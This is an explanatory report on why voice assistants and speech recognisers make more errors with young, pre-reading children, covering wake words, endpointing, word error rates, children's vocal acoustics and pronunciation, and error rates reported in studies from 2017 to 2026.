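# Voice assistants and young children's speech: recognition errors, family workarounds and fairness for children who cannot yet read

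## How does a voice assistant work, and why does it matter to children who cannot yet read?

A voice assistant is a product that listens for spoken requests and answers or acts on them. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant are the best known. People use them to play music, set timers or look things up, through phones, tablets and smart speakers (small loudspeakers with microphones and often no screen). Most assistants rely on automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text. Engineers build this software, also called a recogniser, by training a model on large collections of recordings, most of them from adults. The resulting recogniser makes more mistakes with children than with adults. It makes the most with the youngest children, who cannot type their requests instead because they cannot yet read.

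In an invented example, a four-year-old tells a smart speaker, "Hey Google, play the song about the yellow duck." The speaker announces a song about a yellow truck and starts to play it. The child says, "No, duck!" but the truck song keeps playing. This section follows the child's first request through each step of the assistant's processing.

### From the request to the reply

The child's correction fails because it does not begin with the wake word, the word or phrase that makes an assistant start listening to a request. Until someone says "Hey Google", the device only runs incoming sound through a detector for that phrase. *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021), a paper on speech recognition for languages with few recordings, describes the two ways such a detector can fail. A false positive wakes the device when nobody said the phrase. In a false negative, the detector misses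 the phrase and the user gets no response. A four-year-old cannot tell from the silence whether she spoke too softly, used the wrong name or has a broken speaker.

The mismatch between adult training speech and child users can already matter at this stage. Kutum, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot KWS for Children's Speech using Layer-Wise Features from SSL Models*, trained a conventional keyword detector on 15.5 hours of adult British speech and tested it on 60 children from a collection that spans ages 4 to 14. The keywords were the digits zero to nine, and the detector missed 27% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 15%. When the team gave the detector features from Wav2Vec2, a model that had learned general speech patterns from unlabelled audio, misses fell to about 6% and false alarms to 1%, still without any children's recordings in the detector's own training. These rates don't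 show how often Alexa fails to respond to four-year-olds, because the study tested digits rather than brand names and commercial wake-word detectors are different systems.

Once activated, the device has to detect when the request is over. This is called endpointing, and the simplest method is to wait for a stretch of silence. Young children often pause in the middle of a sentence to find the next word. If a child says "play the song about the" and pauses, the system may stop recording there and process only half the request. It then misses the rest of her sentence, and its reply may well interrupt her.

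The recogniser then searches for the string of words that best fits the recorded clip, based on the sounds and on which words usually follow one another. It may confuse "truck" with "duck", because the two words differ only in their opening consonants, and a four-year-old's opening consonants may not sound like an adult's. This kind of error is harder to notice than silence, because the device still responds, but to the wrong words.

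The text then goes to a language-understanding component, which picks an intent (the kind of thing the speaker wants, such as playing music or setting a timer) and pulls out the entities (the particulars, such as which song or how many minutes). A dialogue manager chooses what to do, a generator words the reply and a speech synthesiser speaks it. Okur, Sahay and colleagues (2023), in *Inspecting Spoken Language Understanding from Kids for Basic Math Learning at Home*, built a chain of this kind at Intel for a maths game and collected recordings from 12 children aged 7 and 8 who played it at home. The game's intents included stating a number and still counting, and its entities were names, colours and numbers.

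The language-understanding component receives the recogniser's text, not the sound, so if that text wrongly contains "truck", the child gets the wrong song even when every later stage works perfectly. Children's short requests also give the later stages little to work with. Utterances in the home recordings that Okur and colleagues used averaged 2.3 words, so one wrong word may be half the request.

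A correct transcript does not guarantee a sensible reply either. For her doctoral dissertation, *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?*, Lovato (2019) placed Google Home Mini speakers for about two weeks with 40 families who had a child aged 5 to 8, and analysed the usage logs. One five-year-old boy asked how a freezer works and got an explanation about a refrigerant that turns from a liquid into a gas. When he asked, "What's the name of the gas?", the assistant replied that oxygen is a pure gas. It had treated his question as a new one, unrelated to the freezer. His mother asked again and mentioned the freezer, but this time the recogniser turned her "gas" into "gods". The first failure was in interpreting the boy's question, and the second was in recognising his mother's speech. Lovato could tell them apart because she had the log, which the boy did not have.

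Some newer assistants replace much of this chain with a single model that takes in audio and produces the spoken reply. Because there is no separate transcript in between, hesitation or tone of voice can in principle influence the answer. The system still needs a way to detect when a request starts and ends. It can also still confuse "duck" with "truck", but there may be no text to inspect afterwards, which makes the mistake harder to trace.

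### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Engineers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate (WER). They line up the transcript with the words the person actually spoke and count three kinds of mistake:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words substituted, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number spoken. The request "play the song about the yellow duck" has seven words. Suppose the recogniser produces "play song about the yellow truck now". It has deleted the first "the", substituted "truck" for "duck" and inserted "now". Three errors in seven words give a WER of 43%.

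WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors but do not increase N, the number of words spoken. If a child says "stop" and the transcript reads "it's a top", there are one substitution and two insertions for one spoken word, so the WER is 300%.

Transcription accuracy, the share of utterances that the recogniser gets entirely right, is a stricter and cruder measure, because an utterance with one wrong word counts as a failure just as one with five does. Neither measure records whether the child got what she asked for. Three possible transcripts of the duck request show how much the two scores and the outcome for the child can differ.

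| Transcript | WER | Whole utterance correct? | What the child probably gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| play the song about the yellow truck | 1/7 = 14% | No | The wrong song |
| play song about a yellow duck | 2/7 = 29% | No | The right song |
| play the song about the yellow duck | 0% | Yes | The right song, or an apology if the service has none |

The transcript with twice the error rate is more useful to the child. WER doesn't reflect this because it gives "the" the same weight as "duck". Averaged over thousands of utterances, WER is still a good way to compare recognisers, or one recogniser's performance on different groups of speakers, but it is a poor guide to what happened to a particular child.

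Lovato measured transcription and answers separately. She and two research assistants listened to each recorded question, checked it against the logged transcript, and rated whether the assistant answered it fully, partly or not at all, or declined to answer. The ten five-year-olds in the analysis asked 535 questions. The assistant transcribed 82% of them correctly, fully answered 42% and declined to answer 27%. Reporting only the transcription figure would make the speaker look about twice as useful as it was. The results come from ten children using one product in 2019 or earlier, and assistants have changed a good deal since, but the gap between the two figures is reason enough to check which measure each study used before comparing studies.

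A useful answer is also the hardest of the three to score. One five-year-old girl in the same study asked how paper is made four times over three days. The first time, the assistant told her how to make paper aeroplanes. The other three times, it explained only how wood becomes pulp, which the raters counted as a partial answer.

### What voice offers before reading

Lovato and Piper (2019), in *Young Children and Voice Search*, reviewed what researchers then knew about children who look for information with digital devices. They focused on children, typically between three and six years old, who can speak in full sentences but cannot yet read and write well enough to search by typing. These are called pre-reading children in this report. Hardly anyone had studied how children of that age search, because until recently they could not. Lovato and Piper therefore reasoned from older children,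 mostly seven and up, and their conclusions about younger ones are informed guesses.

Keyword search was hard even for those older children. In a 2009 study that Lovato and Piper summarise, Druin, Foss and colleagues watched children of 7, 9 and 11 search the internet. The children had trouble typing, spelling and choosing search terms. They looked at the keyboard while they typed, so they missed their typing errors and the search engine's suggestions on the screen. Parents in the study proposed voice input as the remedy.

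A microphone would have solved only part of the problem, because it does not help a child break a question into simpler ones. The researchers also asked the children on which day of the week the US vice-president's birthday would fall the following year. To answer, a child has to find out who the vice-president is, then look up the date of birth, then consult a calendar. None of the children managed it, and the seven-year-olds did not try.

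Voice does suit the way children ask questions, though. From the first CD-ROM encyclopedias onwards, researchers had noticed children typing whole questions into search fields that could only match keywords, and getting no results. Later search engines handled sentences better. In a study with the German version of Google, 21 children aged 8 to 10 had to find out whether all kangaroos have pouches and how the young stay inside. Eight of the 13 who typed natural questions solved both parts, compared with 3 of the 8 who used keywords. The groups were very small and the children chose their own method, so the better searchers may have preferred sentences. Still, typing whole questions, a habit teachers once tried to correct, was no longer an obstacle, and four-year-olds ask voice assistants questions in the same way.

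Video also helps children who cannot read a page of results, because they can choose a picture and watch. Lovato and Piper attribute young searchers' new independence to voice input and video results together. The interviews in Lovato's dissertation support this on a small scale. At least four five-year-olds showed her how they used voice search or Siri. One girl's YouTube history contained "a bug", "big kids songs" and "how people exercise". A father seemed surprised to learn that his five-year-old son could find dinosaur videos by speaking.

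Lovato and Piper trace some of the remaining difficulties to a child's developing sense of what others know. A young child may ask "where was this made?" about a toy in her hand, without realising that the device cannot see it.

Children who cannot yet read differ in two ways from other users whom a recogniser serves badly: they cannot type a request instead, and they cannot check a written transcript. An adult whose request fails three times can type it on a phone, but a four-year-old can only say it again, fetch someone or give up. The search fields in Google's and YouTube's apps display the spoken query as text. A reader who sees the word "truck" there can tell why the truck song came up and which word to repeat more carefully, but a child who cannot read the word learns neither from it. Pictures help a little, because a screen full of lorries is a fair sign that something went wrong.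 A speaker with no screen does not show anyone the transcript, but an adult can usually guess from the reply what the recogniser got wrong, or open the log.

For a child who cannot yet read, the assistant's answer is no easier to check than the transcript, and children start to trust devices early. According to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), which draws on experiments by the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman, seven-year-olds would often rather get facts from technology than from a teacher or another adult, though they know little about how the devices work.

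### How many young children use voice assistants

The best recent figures come from the United States, where the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,054 parents of children aged 12 or younger in May 2025 (McClain, Sidoti and colleagues, 2025, *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*). Overall, 37% said their child uses or interacts with a voice assistant. Among parents of children aged 2 to 4, the share was 27%, about the same as the 26% in Pew's 2020 survey. Among parents of children aged 5 to 7, it fell from 46% to 36%. AI chatbots had not made up for this decline by then, as only 3% of parents of 5- to 7-year-olds said their child used one.

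An earlier poll by Common Sense Media and SurveyMonkey, which Lovato cites, put the share at 59% for ages 2 to 8. Pew's figures deserve more weight because Pew uses panels that it and its partner recruit by randomly sampling home addresses. But Pew asked whether the child "ever" uses an assistant, even just to listen to music, so its figures don't separate daily use from a single try. The age bands also don't match the pre-reading years, since many seven-year-olds read. And parents don't always know whether their child uses an assistant. In Lovato's study, the mother of one five-year-old ticked the box for never having used a voice assistant, but during the interview her daughter showed how she uses Siri on an iPad.

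## How does young children's speech differ from adults', and why does that mislead a recogniser?

Four-year-olds have higher voices and shorter throats and mouths than adults. They also drop sounds, swap one sound for another, stop mid-phrase and build sentences that an adult wouldn't. Any of these differences could mislead a recogniser trained on adult recordings, and papers on children's speech tend to list them all as causes. Researchers have shown that removing some of these differences reduces errors, but for others they have shown only that children and adults differ.

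### Pitch, resonance and the length of the vocal tract

Lee, Potamianos and Narayanan (1999), in *Acoustics of children's speech*, analysed the speech of 436 children aged 5 to 17 and 56 adults. They found that as children grow, their speech sounds get shorter, their voices get lower and the resonances of their vowels fall in frequency. Each child's speech also becomes less variable.

Pitch comes from the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx that open and close as air passes between them. Their rate of vibration is called the fundamental frequency, and shorter folds vibrate faster. *Normative study of vocal acoustic parameters from children* (Tavares, de Labio and Martins, 2015) measured this frequency in 240 children without voice problems, 30 boys and 30 girls in each age group, as they held the vowel "ah" for a few seconds.

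| Age | Boys, average | Girls, average |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 275 Hz | 257 Hz |
| 6–7 | 243 Hz | 259 Hz |
| 8–9 | 227 Hz | 230 Hz |
| 10–11 | 222 Hz | 234 Hz |

For comparison, Tavares and her co-authors give normal ranges of 80 to 150 Hz for men and 150 to 250 Hz for women. The differences between boys and girls were not statistically significant, but children of the same age varied a good deal, with a standard deviation in the youngest group of 24 Hz for boys and 29 Hz for girls. *Epidemiological study of dysphonia in 4-12 year-old children* reports similar averages for ages 4 to 6, of 259 Hz for boys and 256 Hz for girls. Wertzner, Schreiber and Amaro (2005), in *Analysis of fundamental frequency, jitter, shimmer and vocal intensity in children*, cite earlier work with higher averages, between 291 and 300 Hz. A child shouting a request across the kitchen probably has a higher pitch than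 one holding a vowel in a quiet room.

Listeners identify a vowel by its formants rather than its pitch, since anyone can sing "ee" and "ah" on the same note. Formants are the resonances of the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips. Moving the tongue and jaw changes the passage's shape, which shifts the formants relative to one another, while the passage's length determines how high they are overall.

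A plain tube is a fair model of the vocal tract during the neutral vowel at the start of "about". The vocal folds close one end and the lips leave the other open. Such a tube resonates at frequencies for which a quarter of a wavelength fits into its length, or three quarters, or five quarters, and so on. In symbols:

F = (2n − 1)c / 4L

F is the frequency of the nth resonance, c is the speed of sound (about 350 metres per second in warm, moist air) and L is the length of the tube in metres. For a man's vocal tract of 17 cm, the first resonance is 350 / (4 × 0.17), or about 515 Hz, and the next two are about 1,544 and 2,574 Hz. For a small child's tract of 11 cm, the first is 350 / (4 × 0.11), or about 795 Hz, and the next two are about 2,386 and 3,977 Hz. Each of the child's resonances is about 1.55 times (17/11) as high as the man's corresponding resonance, although both speakers are making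 the same vowel.

In *Corner vowels in males and females ages 4 to 20 years*, Vorperian, Kent and colleagues (2019) recorded 190 people saying short words such as "bead", "boot", "bat" and "hot". In the "ee" vowel, the first formant of four-year-old boys was 1.42 times as high as men's, and the fourth was 1.57 times as high. The tube model gets the size of the shift about right, but it predicts the same ratio for every formant, and the measured ratios differ. A child's head has different proportions from an adult's, so multiplying every frequency by the same factor will not turn a boy's vowels exactly into a man's.

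A recogniser trained on adult speech associates certain frequency patterns with certain vowels. In a man's speech, a first resonance near 800 Hz usually belongs to an open vowel like the one in "father". A young child's neutral vowel can have its first resonance near the same frequency, so a recogniser that does not adjust for the child's size may match it to the wrong vowel.

### Why a high voice makes vowels harder to identify

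High pitch creates a separate problem. The vocal folds produce sound mainly at multiples of the voice's fundamental frequency, called harmonics. A voice with a fundamental frequency of 300 Hz has energy at 300, 600, 900 and 1,200 Hz and so on, and very little in between. The vocal tract amplifies the harmonics near a resonance, and the resonance shows up in a recording only through them.

The child in the tube example has her first resonance at 795 Hz. With a 300 Hz voice, her nearest harmonics are at 600 and 900 Hz, so the recording has almost no sound at 795 Hz. A program that took the nearest harmonic for the peak would place it at 900 Hz, more than 100 Hz too high. A man with a 100 Hz voice has harmonics at 400, 500 and 600 Hz, which follow the shape of his resonance at 515 Hz quite closely, and the same program would be only 15 Hz off.

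The child's apparent peak also moves when her pitch changes. If her voice slides from 300 to 265 Hz during the word, the third harmonic drops from 900 to 795 Hz and reaches the resonance. The recorded pattern then looks different, even though she has not changed the vowel.

Human experts have the same difficulty. Vorperian's examiners inspected the sound spectrum of each vowel and left out any measurement they could not agree on. They could not get a complete set of third-formant readings from repeated "oo" words for 7 of the 43 children under eight, but they did for everyone older.

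Many recognisers first cut the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and pass each slice through filters that each record the energy in one band of frequencies. Ghai and Sinha (2010), in *Exploring the Effect of Differences in the Acoustic Correlates*, point out that the lowest filters are only about 100 Hz wide. With a 100 Hz voice, each of these filters picks up roughly one harmonic, and together they give a smooth outline of the resonances. With a 300 Hz voice, one filter picks up a harmonic while its neighbours pick up none, so the outline has false bumps below about 1,000 Hz, where the first formant lies.

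### What happens when researchers remove the differences

Potamianos and Narayanan showed in *Robust recognition of children's speech* that models trained on adults make more errors the younger the child is. Many features of speech change together as children grow, so this result doesn't identify which one causes the errors. To find out, Ghai and Sinha later trained a recogniser on 197 adults reading strings of digits and tested it on 101 children aged 6 to 15 doing the same. Digits leave little room for differences in vocabulary or grammar. The word error rate was 0.43% for adults and 11.37% for children. Ghai and Sinha then altered the children's recordings, shifting one property at a time towards adult values, and repeated the test.

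| Property shifted towards adult values | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.37% |
| Formants | 2.95% |
| Pitch | 9.64% |
| Speaking rate | 10.31% |
| Three measures of how the vocal folds open and close, one at a time | 11.01% to 11.32% |

Correcting the formants removed about three quarters of the errors. Lowering the pitch helped less on average, but it helped a lot with the highest voices. In the 202 recordings with an average pitch above 300 Hz, it cut the error rate from 39% to 30%. For voices below 250 Hz, the rate fell only from 6.5% to 6.0%. The remaining 30% is to be expected, since the highest voices tend to belong to small children, who also have the highest formants.

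The last row of the table suggests that even an obvious difference between children's and adults' voices may cause no recognition errors. Children's vocal folds open and close in a clearly different way from adults', which makes their voices breathier, yet correcting for this did not reliably change the errors. Ghai and Sinha explain that adults already vary so much in this respect that the recogniser has learned to handle it.

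The effects do not simply add up. Correcting formants, pitch and speaking rate together gave an error rate of 3.55%, worse than correcting formants alone, until the two researchers refined the procedure and lowered it to 2.25%.

This is the clearest evidence that the acoustic mismatch causes errors, but it comes from school-age children. Only 8 of the 101 were 6 or 7, and none was younger. The audio contained nothing above 4,000 Hz, so it would barely have included the third resonance of the child in the tube example. The recogniser also predates the large neural networks in use today, which learn from far more varied speech.

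Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, examined four neural models, including OpenAI's Whisper, using scripted recordings from almost 1,000 American children, from kindergarten (age 5 to 6) to tenth grade. They first diagrammed their assumptions about which factors influence which, covering age, gender, background noise, the rarity of the words, the number of words in the recording, and a pronunciation score. Then they estimated how much each factor changed the errors. Age and the number of words had the two largest effects in all four models, and the models made fewer errors on older children's speech. Gender had little effect.

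In that diagram, age stands for the child's physical development. But a six-year-old differs from a twelve-year-old in skill as well as size, so the estimate for age reflects much more than vocal tract length. The result fits Ghai and Sinha's experiment and extends it to modern models, but it doesn't isolate the formants as their experiment did.

### One child, several versions of a word

Young children's speech is inconsistent, so a recogniser cannot rely on a single fixed correction for how it differs from adults'. In *Acoustics of children's speech*, the length of individual sounds and its variability dropped quickly between the ages of 9 and 12 and reached adult levels at about 12. The variation in one child's pitch and formants took another two or three years to settle. Vorperian and her colleagues compared two recordings of the same word by the same speaker, with speakers as young as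 four, and also found that the differences shrank with age.

They attribute this mainly to the slow development of control over the tongue, lips and larynx, and partly to growth. They acknowledge that some of the variation may be measurement error, since formants are harder to measure in a high voice. The recogniser has the same trouble measuring them, so measurement error and real variation in the speech affect it in the same way.

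When each vowel covers a wider range, neighbouring vowels overlap. Ghai and Sinha cite earlier work in which vowel classification was about 60% accurate for five-year-olds and 90% for adults. The child with the duck song may say her second "duck" differently from her first without being able to explain or control the difference, so if repeating the word works, it may be by luck.

### "Top", "getti" and "wice"

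Young children have small, high, unsteady voices, and they also often say different sounds from the ones an adult would. *Understanding Children's Speech Productions*, by Yu, Bagga and Johnson, describes three regular patterns in young English speakers. Children simplify the beginnings of words, so "stop" becomes "top". They leave out unstressed syllables, so "spaghetti" becomes "getti". They also replace some sounds with others, so "rice" becomes "wice".

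These mispronunciations cause trouble in different ways. "Wice" is not a word, so a recogniser will look for a similar one and may well choose "rice", particularly after "I want some". "Getti" has lost a syllable and now sounds closer to "Getty" or "jetty" than to "spaghetti". "Top" is the worst case because it is an ordinary word that matches the sound perfectly. When a child says "top!" to end a song, nothing in the sound indicates that she meant "stop".

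Adults who know young children often understand such words anyway. Yu and colleagues recorded the same 12 children at ages 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5, saying 32 words one at a time, and also recorded 12 adults. To compare people with Siri, they had 48 young adults, 7 mothers and Siri transcribe the recordings. People did better than Siri at every age. Both groups of listeners and Siri did worst with the children at 2.5 years, when the mothers were the most accurate, getting 86% of the words right.

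The mothers heard single words, without a sentence to help, and still identified about six in seven of those spoken by two-and-a-half-year-olds. The recordings therefore contained enough information for a practised listener to identify most of the words, so unclear speech can't explain all of Siri's errors. Siri also made kinds of errors with the children that people did not make. The three researchers suspect that it was trained on too little speech from young children, which is likely, but they did not compare versions of Siri with different training. Single words may also have put Siri at a particular disadvantage, because recognisers rely heavily on neighbouring words.

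There is some direct evidence that pronunciation causes errors. In *Improving speech recognition for children using acoustic adaptation and pronunciation modeling*, Shivakumar, Potamianos and colleagues (2014) adjusted a recogniser to allow for children's pronunciations and saw promising improvements, though they called the study preliminary. Singh and colleagues also found an effect of pronunciation, smaller than that of age. The size of this effect is hard to interpret because their pronunciation score came from software that compares a recording with expected sounds, and a correct vowel from a very small vocal tract might also score badly. If so, some of the "pronunciation" effect is due to formants. They also found that the rarity of the words affected the pronunciation score more than the child's age did, which is easier to accept, as a child who says "duck" clearly may still stumble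 over "excavator".

### Stress, pauses and restarts

In English, a stressed syllable is longer and usually louder and higher than its neighbours, and it keeps its full vowel. Unstressed syllables are reduced, so the first and last vowels in an adult's "banana" are short and neutral. A young child may drop the first syllable and say "nana", just as "spaghetti" becomes "getti". Or she may keep all three syllables and give them nearly equal weight, so the word sounds like "bah-nah-nah".

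When children stress syllables evenly, the changes in vowel length and quality could mislead a recogniser. Pitch matters less because the filter-based features described above are designed to smooth out much of it. None of the experiments in this section corrected children's stress and counted the errors again, so even stress is only a plausible cause.

The children in Ghai and Sinha's recordings spoke an average of 1.79 syllables per second, compared with 2.03 for the adults. Speeding up the children's speech lowered the error rate from 11.37% to 10.31%. The recogniser was trained on adult speech, so its model of how long each part of a digit lasts was a poor match for children's longer sounds. But changing the overall speed does not correct uneven timing within a word. Lee, Potamianos and Narayanan (1997) found in *Analysis of children's speech* that children under ten have a wider range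 of vowel lengths as well as longer stretches of speech overall.

Pauses cause trouble at endpointing, when the assistant detects the end of a request. If it stops recording after 0.8 seconds of silence, few adults will notice, but a four-year-old who needs a second and a half to find the word "duck" will be cut off. Waiting two seconds would let her finish but delay answers to everyone else.

The important word in a request is often the last one, so cutting the request off can lose it. The shorter request that remains is also harder to recognise.

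The recognition tests described here could not have detected this mechanism, because researchers gave the recognisers finished recordings in which a person or a script had already set where the speech began and ended. A system could do well on such recordings and still interrupt children at home. Measuring the problem requires a live device, or at least recordings that include the silences.

In a restart, the child keeps talking but goes back over words already begun. In a set of recordings from Italy, a child describing a picture said "poi vedo un ga-" and then began again with "un gatto che ha paura delle api" ("then I see a ca- … a cat that is afraid of the bees"). A person hears one sentence with a false start. A recogniser may leave out the fragment "ga-", which does no harm, or turn it into a word that the child never said.

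### A preference for adult sentences

The classic way for a recogniser to combine the sounds with the usual order of words is to choose the word string W for which this product is largest:

P(X | W) × P(W)

X is the recording. The first factor measures how well the sounds fit the words, and the second measures how probable the words are regardless of the recording. The second factor comes from a language model trained on large amounts of text, nearly all of it written by adults.

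Suppose, as an invented example, that a child says "the duck goed away". The sounds fit "goed" four times better than "goes", but "goes" is a thousand times more common after "the duck" in the training text. Multiplying the two scores favours "goes" by 250 to 1, so the transcript says "the duck goes away", which is a harmless error here. The same arithmetic turns "wice" into "rice", so the language model often helps a young child.

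It works against her when she wants something unusual or says it in an unusual way. If requests for truck songs are much more common than requests for duck songs, the recogniser will interpret a slightly unclear "duck" as "truck". Many newer recognisers replace the two separate factors with one network, but they also learn from adults' sentences and pick up similar tendencies.

These experiments do not show how many recognition errors children's grammar causes. Ghai and Sinha chose digits to keep grammar out of the test, and Singh and colleagues used scripted words and sentences, so the children were not making up their own. Grammar remains a plausible cause, as do stress and pauses.

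The evidence is better on the length of what a child says. In Singh and colleagues' analysis, recordings with fewer words had more errors in all four models. Length affected word substitutions more than age did, about twice as much in Wav2Vec2 and one and a half times as much in Whisper. A short recording gives the model few neighbouring words to use as context. However, children in the higher grades mostly read single words, from different lists than the younger children, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of length from that of what the children read. The effect of length persisted after further training on children's speech. This is a problem for young children, whose requests, like the answers in Intel's maths game, are often only two or three words long.

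### Speech that goes missing

A recogniser can also miss speech altogether. It has to distinguish speech from background noise before it can choose between words, and it may mistake a quiet, high, indistinct voice for noise. Barbaro, Gena and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* that this often happens to young children.

Broca is a tool for speech therapists, who need to know exactly which sounds a child made, mistakes included. It therefore outputs phonemes (the individual speech sounds of a language) instead of words. One child in the recordings said "muota" for "nuota" ("swims"), and a therapist needs to see that "m". Its developers first trained Broca on eight days of adult Italian speech, then on 165 minutes of speech from 15 children, chosen from a group aged about three and a half to six and a half. The children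 had described pictures and done standard language tests, and therapists had written down every sound by hand.

The team scored the results by counting errors as for WER, but in phonemes rather than words. A deletion is a phoneme that the child produced and the system left out.

| System | Phonemes deleted | Phonemes substituted | Total phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, with its text converted to phonemes | 17.69% | 10.32% | 33.24% |
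| Broca, adult speech only | 17.74% | 7.44% | 27.76% |
| Broca, after 165 minutes of children's speech | 8.60% | 4.42% | 16.10% |

Three models that do well on adult speech left out between 26% and 31% of the children's phonemes. Training another model on less than three hours of children's speech cut deletions by half. Barbaro and colleagues conclude that systems trained only on adults struggle "even to recognize children's speech as speech".

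The improvement is large, but the numbers do not fully support the explanation. A deletion shows only that a sound is missing from the output, not that the system took it for noise. The missing phonemes may be single consonants scattered through words that the system otherwise recognised. Whisper also produces conventional written text, so if it leaves out a false start like "un ga-", the score counts those sounds as deletions. It is also uncertain whether Whisper was trained only on adult speech, because OpenAI has not published a full list of the recordings.

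The second round of training also introduced Broca to spontaneous speech. Its adult recordings were of people reading books aloud, while the children talked freely about pictures, and the therapists transcribed all their hesitations and restarts. Some of the gain may come from learning spontaneous speech or the therapists' way of transcribing it, rather than from learning how children sound. A test with adults describing the same pictures would have helped to separate these effects. The paper also describes the children's speech inconsistently, as impaired in some places and mostly typical in others, and impaired speech may produce more deletions.

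In English recordings, by contrast, Singh and colleagues found that a smaller version of Whisper left out only 2.4% of the words kindergarten children said. Its most common error with these five- and six-year-olds was adding words that nobody had said. The added words equalled 47% of the number the children had spoken, compared with 10% for children one grade higher. The two studies are not directly comparable, because this one counted words rather than phonemes and used scripted recordings that reviewers had marked as good. Still, the results suggest that missing speech is not the typical failure of every recogniser with every young child.

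## How much worse is speech recognition for young children?

In 2026, one of the best open recognisers for children's speech still made about 31 errors for every 100 words that three- and four-year-olds spoke. Leading recognisers make six or seven on standard tests with adults. Nearly every study finds a large gap, but its size varies widely. For children of kindergarten age or younger, published word error rates (WERs) range from 21% to more than 100%.

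### From the first tests to the 2024 retest

In 2017, Kennedy, Lemaignan and colleagues tested whether speech recognisers were good enough for robots to hold conversations with young children (*Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*). They recorded 11 children, aged 4.9 on average, at an English primary school. The children repeated numbers and short sentences such as "the horse is in the stable", and retold a picture book about a boy and his dog searching for a lost frog. The retellings contained 222 sentences, averaging 7.8 words each. The team ran the recordings through off-the-shelf recognisers from Google, Microsoft and Nuance, and through the open-source PocketSphinx.

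Google's recogniser did best, but it transcribed only 6.8% of the retold sentences exactly. Microsoft's transcribed 0.5% and the other two none. When a child said "then the rat looked at the dog", Google's transcript was "then the wraps looks at the dog" and PocketSphinx's was "look i personally". Even when the team ignored small grammatical slips, such as "a" for "the", Google's recogniser got fewer than one sentence in five right. Kennedy and colleagues advised against relying on speech recognition for robots that interact with children without a human operator.

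Yeung and Alwan (2018), in *On the Difficulties of Automatic Speech Recognition for Kindergarten-Aged Children*, compared word recognition across school grades from kindergarten to tenth, using recognisers trained for particular grades. Results were far worse for kindergarteners than for first-graders, who are only a year older. A recogniser trained on first-graders could work better for kindergarteners than one trained on other kindergarteners. Yeung and Alwan attributed this to how much speech varies at that age, and argued that kindergarteners need separate tests because a single score for "children" hides their results.

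The same drop appears in newer models. In the scripted American recordings that Singh and colleagues analysed, a small version of Whisper had a WER of 84.6% for kindergarteners and 37.5% for first graders. Most of that difference came from words Whisper added that nobody had said. But Wav2Vec2 added far fewer words and its WER still fell from 66.8% to 42.4%, so the drop is not unique to Whisper.

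In *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, Janssens, Verhelst and colleagues (2024) reused Kennedy's recordings of the 11 children. They tested Google's and Microsoft's current cloud services and several sizes of Whisper on the repeated and retold sentences. The table shows results for the largest Whisper model, which performed best of the Whisper sizes.

| Recogniser and year of test | Sentences exactly right | Right apart from small slips | WER |
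|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | 7.5% | 20.3% | not reported |
| Google, 2024 | 9.6% | 14.7% | 49.0% |
| Microsoft Azure, 2024 | 23.5% | 43.0% | 30.3% |
| Whisper, 2024 | 36.8% | 60.3% | 21.3% |

Whisper performed much better than any recogniser from 2016, while Google's service had barely changed. The test conditions made the task easier for all of them. The recordings came from a studio microphone, and a person had already cut them into sentences, so no recogniser had to detect when a child had finished speaking. Kennedy's team had also put the recordings and transcripts online in 2016, so Whisper's training data may have included some of them.

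### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

According to DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning*, leading recognisers in June 2025 had a word error rate of 6 to 7% on adults and 40 to 76% on children under six. DrivenData, which runs data-science competitions, made this comparison while preparing one on children's speech. The range for children covers only two systems, Whisper and KidWhisper (a version of Whisper with extra training on children's speech), tested on three collections of preschool speech. The adult figure comes from a public leaderboard that uses other recordings, so some of the gap may come from harder recordings rather than younger speakers.

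A fairer comparison uses children and adults in the same room. *Evaluation of state-of-the-art ASR Models in Child-Adult Interactions* (Ashvin, Lahiri and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on 165 conversations between a clinician and a child, recorded during autism assessments. The best model, the largest Whisper, had a WER of 55.8% on the children and 26.0% on the adults. These adults were much harder to transcribe than those on the leaderboard, but the children's error rate was still about twice as high. The children were 3 to 13 years old, averaging 8.6, and about half were autistic, so the ratio for typical four-year-olds could be quite different.

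When the team trained Whisper further on only the adults' speech from the sessions, its WER on children who were not in the training data fell from 54% to 46%, the same gain as from training only on children's speech. Ashvin and colleagues suspect that the model was adapting to the sound of the recordings, which depends on the room and microphones. The adults' WER fell further, from 27% to 13%, so the children's error rate rose from twice the adults' to three and a half times.

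The most useful recent figures by age come from recordings DrivenData assembled for its competition. *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition* (Li, 2026) used them to test NVIDIA's Parakeet, a general English recogniser, before any further training on children's speech. DrivenData has since released pasketti-word, a recogniser it adapted to children's speech. The test sets for the two rows below are not identical.

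| Recogniser | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–7 | Ages 8–11 | Ages 12 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet, without further training on children | 58.2% | 34.2% | 14.7% | 41.1% |
| pasketti-word | 31% | 11% | 10% | 5% |

With pasketti-word, the error rate is almost the same for children aged 5 to 7 as for those aged 8 to 11. For children aged 3 and 4, it is about three times as high as for either older group, and nearly five times as high as for adults in the leaderboard comparison. The rate for the youngest group is also the least certain in Li's test, which included only 13 of these children and less than two hours of their speech.

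Parakeet's jump to 41.1% among the oldest children can't be an effect of growing up, because their recordings were all single words, whereas most of those from the 8-to-11 group were longer passages read aloud. Li therefore warns against treating differences between the age groups as purely developmental. The three- and four-year-olds recorded a mix of single words and short utterances, so some of their errors may also come from the task.

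An average across all ages would hide most of this difference. Parakeet's overall WER was 23.8%, less than half its rate for the youngest children, because 12 of the test's 20 hours came from the 8-to-11 group. After Li trained small add-on modules on children's speech, the overall WER fell to about 12%, close to that of some transcription of adult speech, but the rate for three- and four-year-olds was still about 37%.

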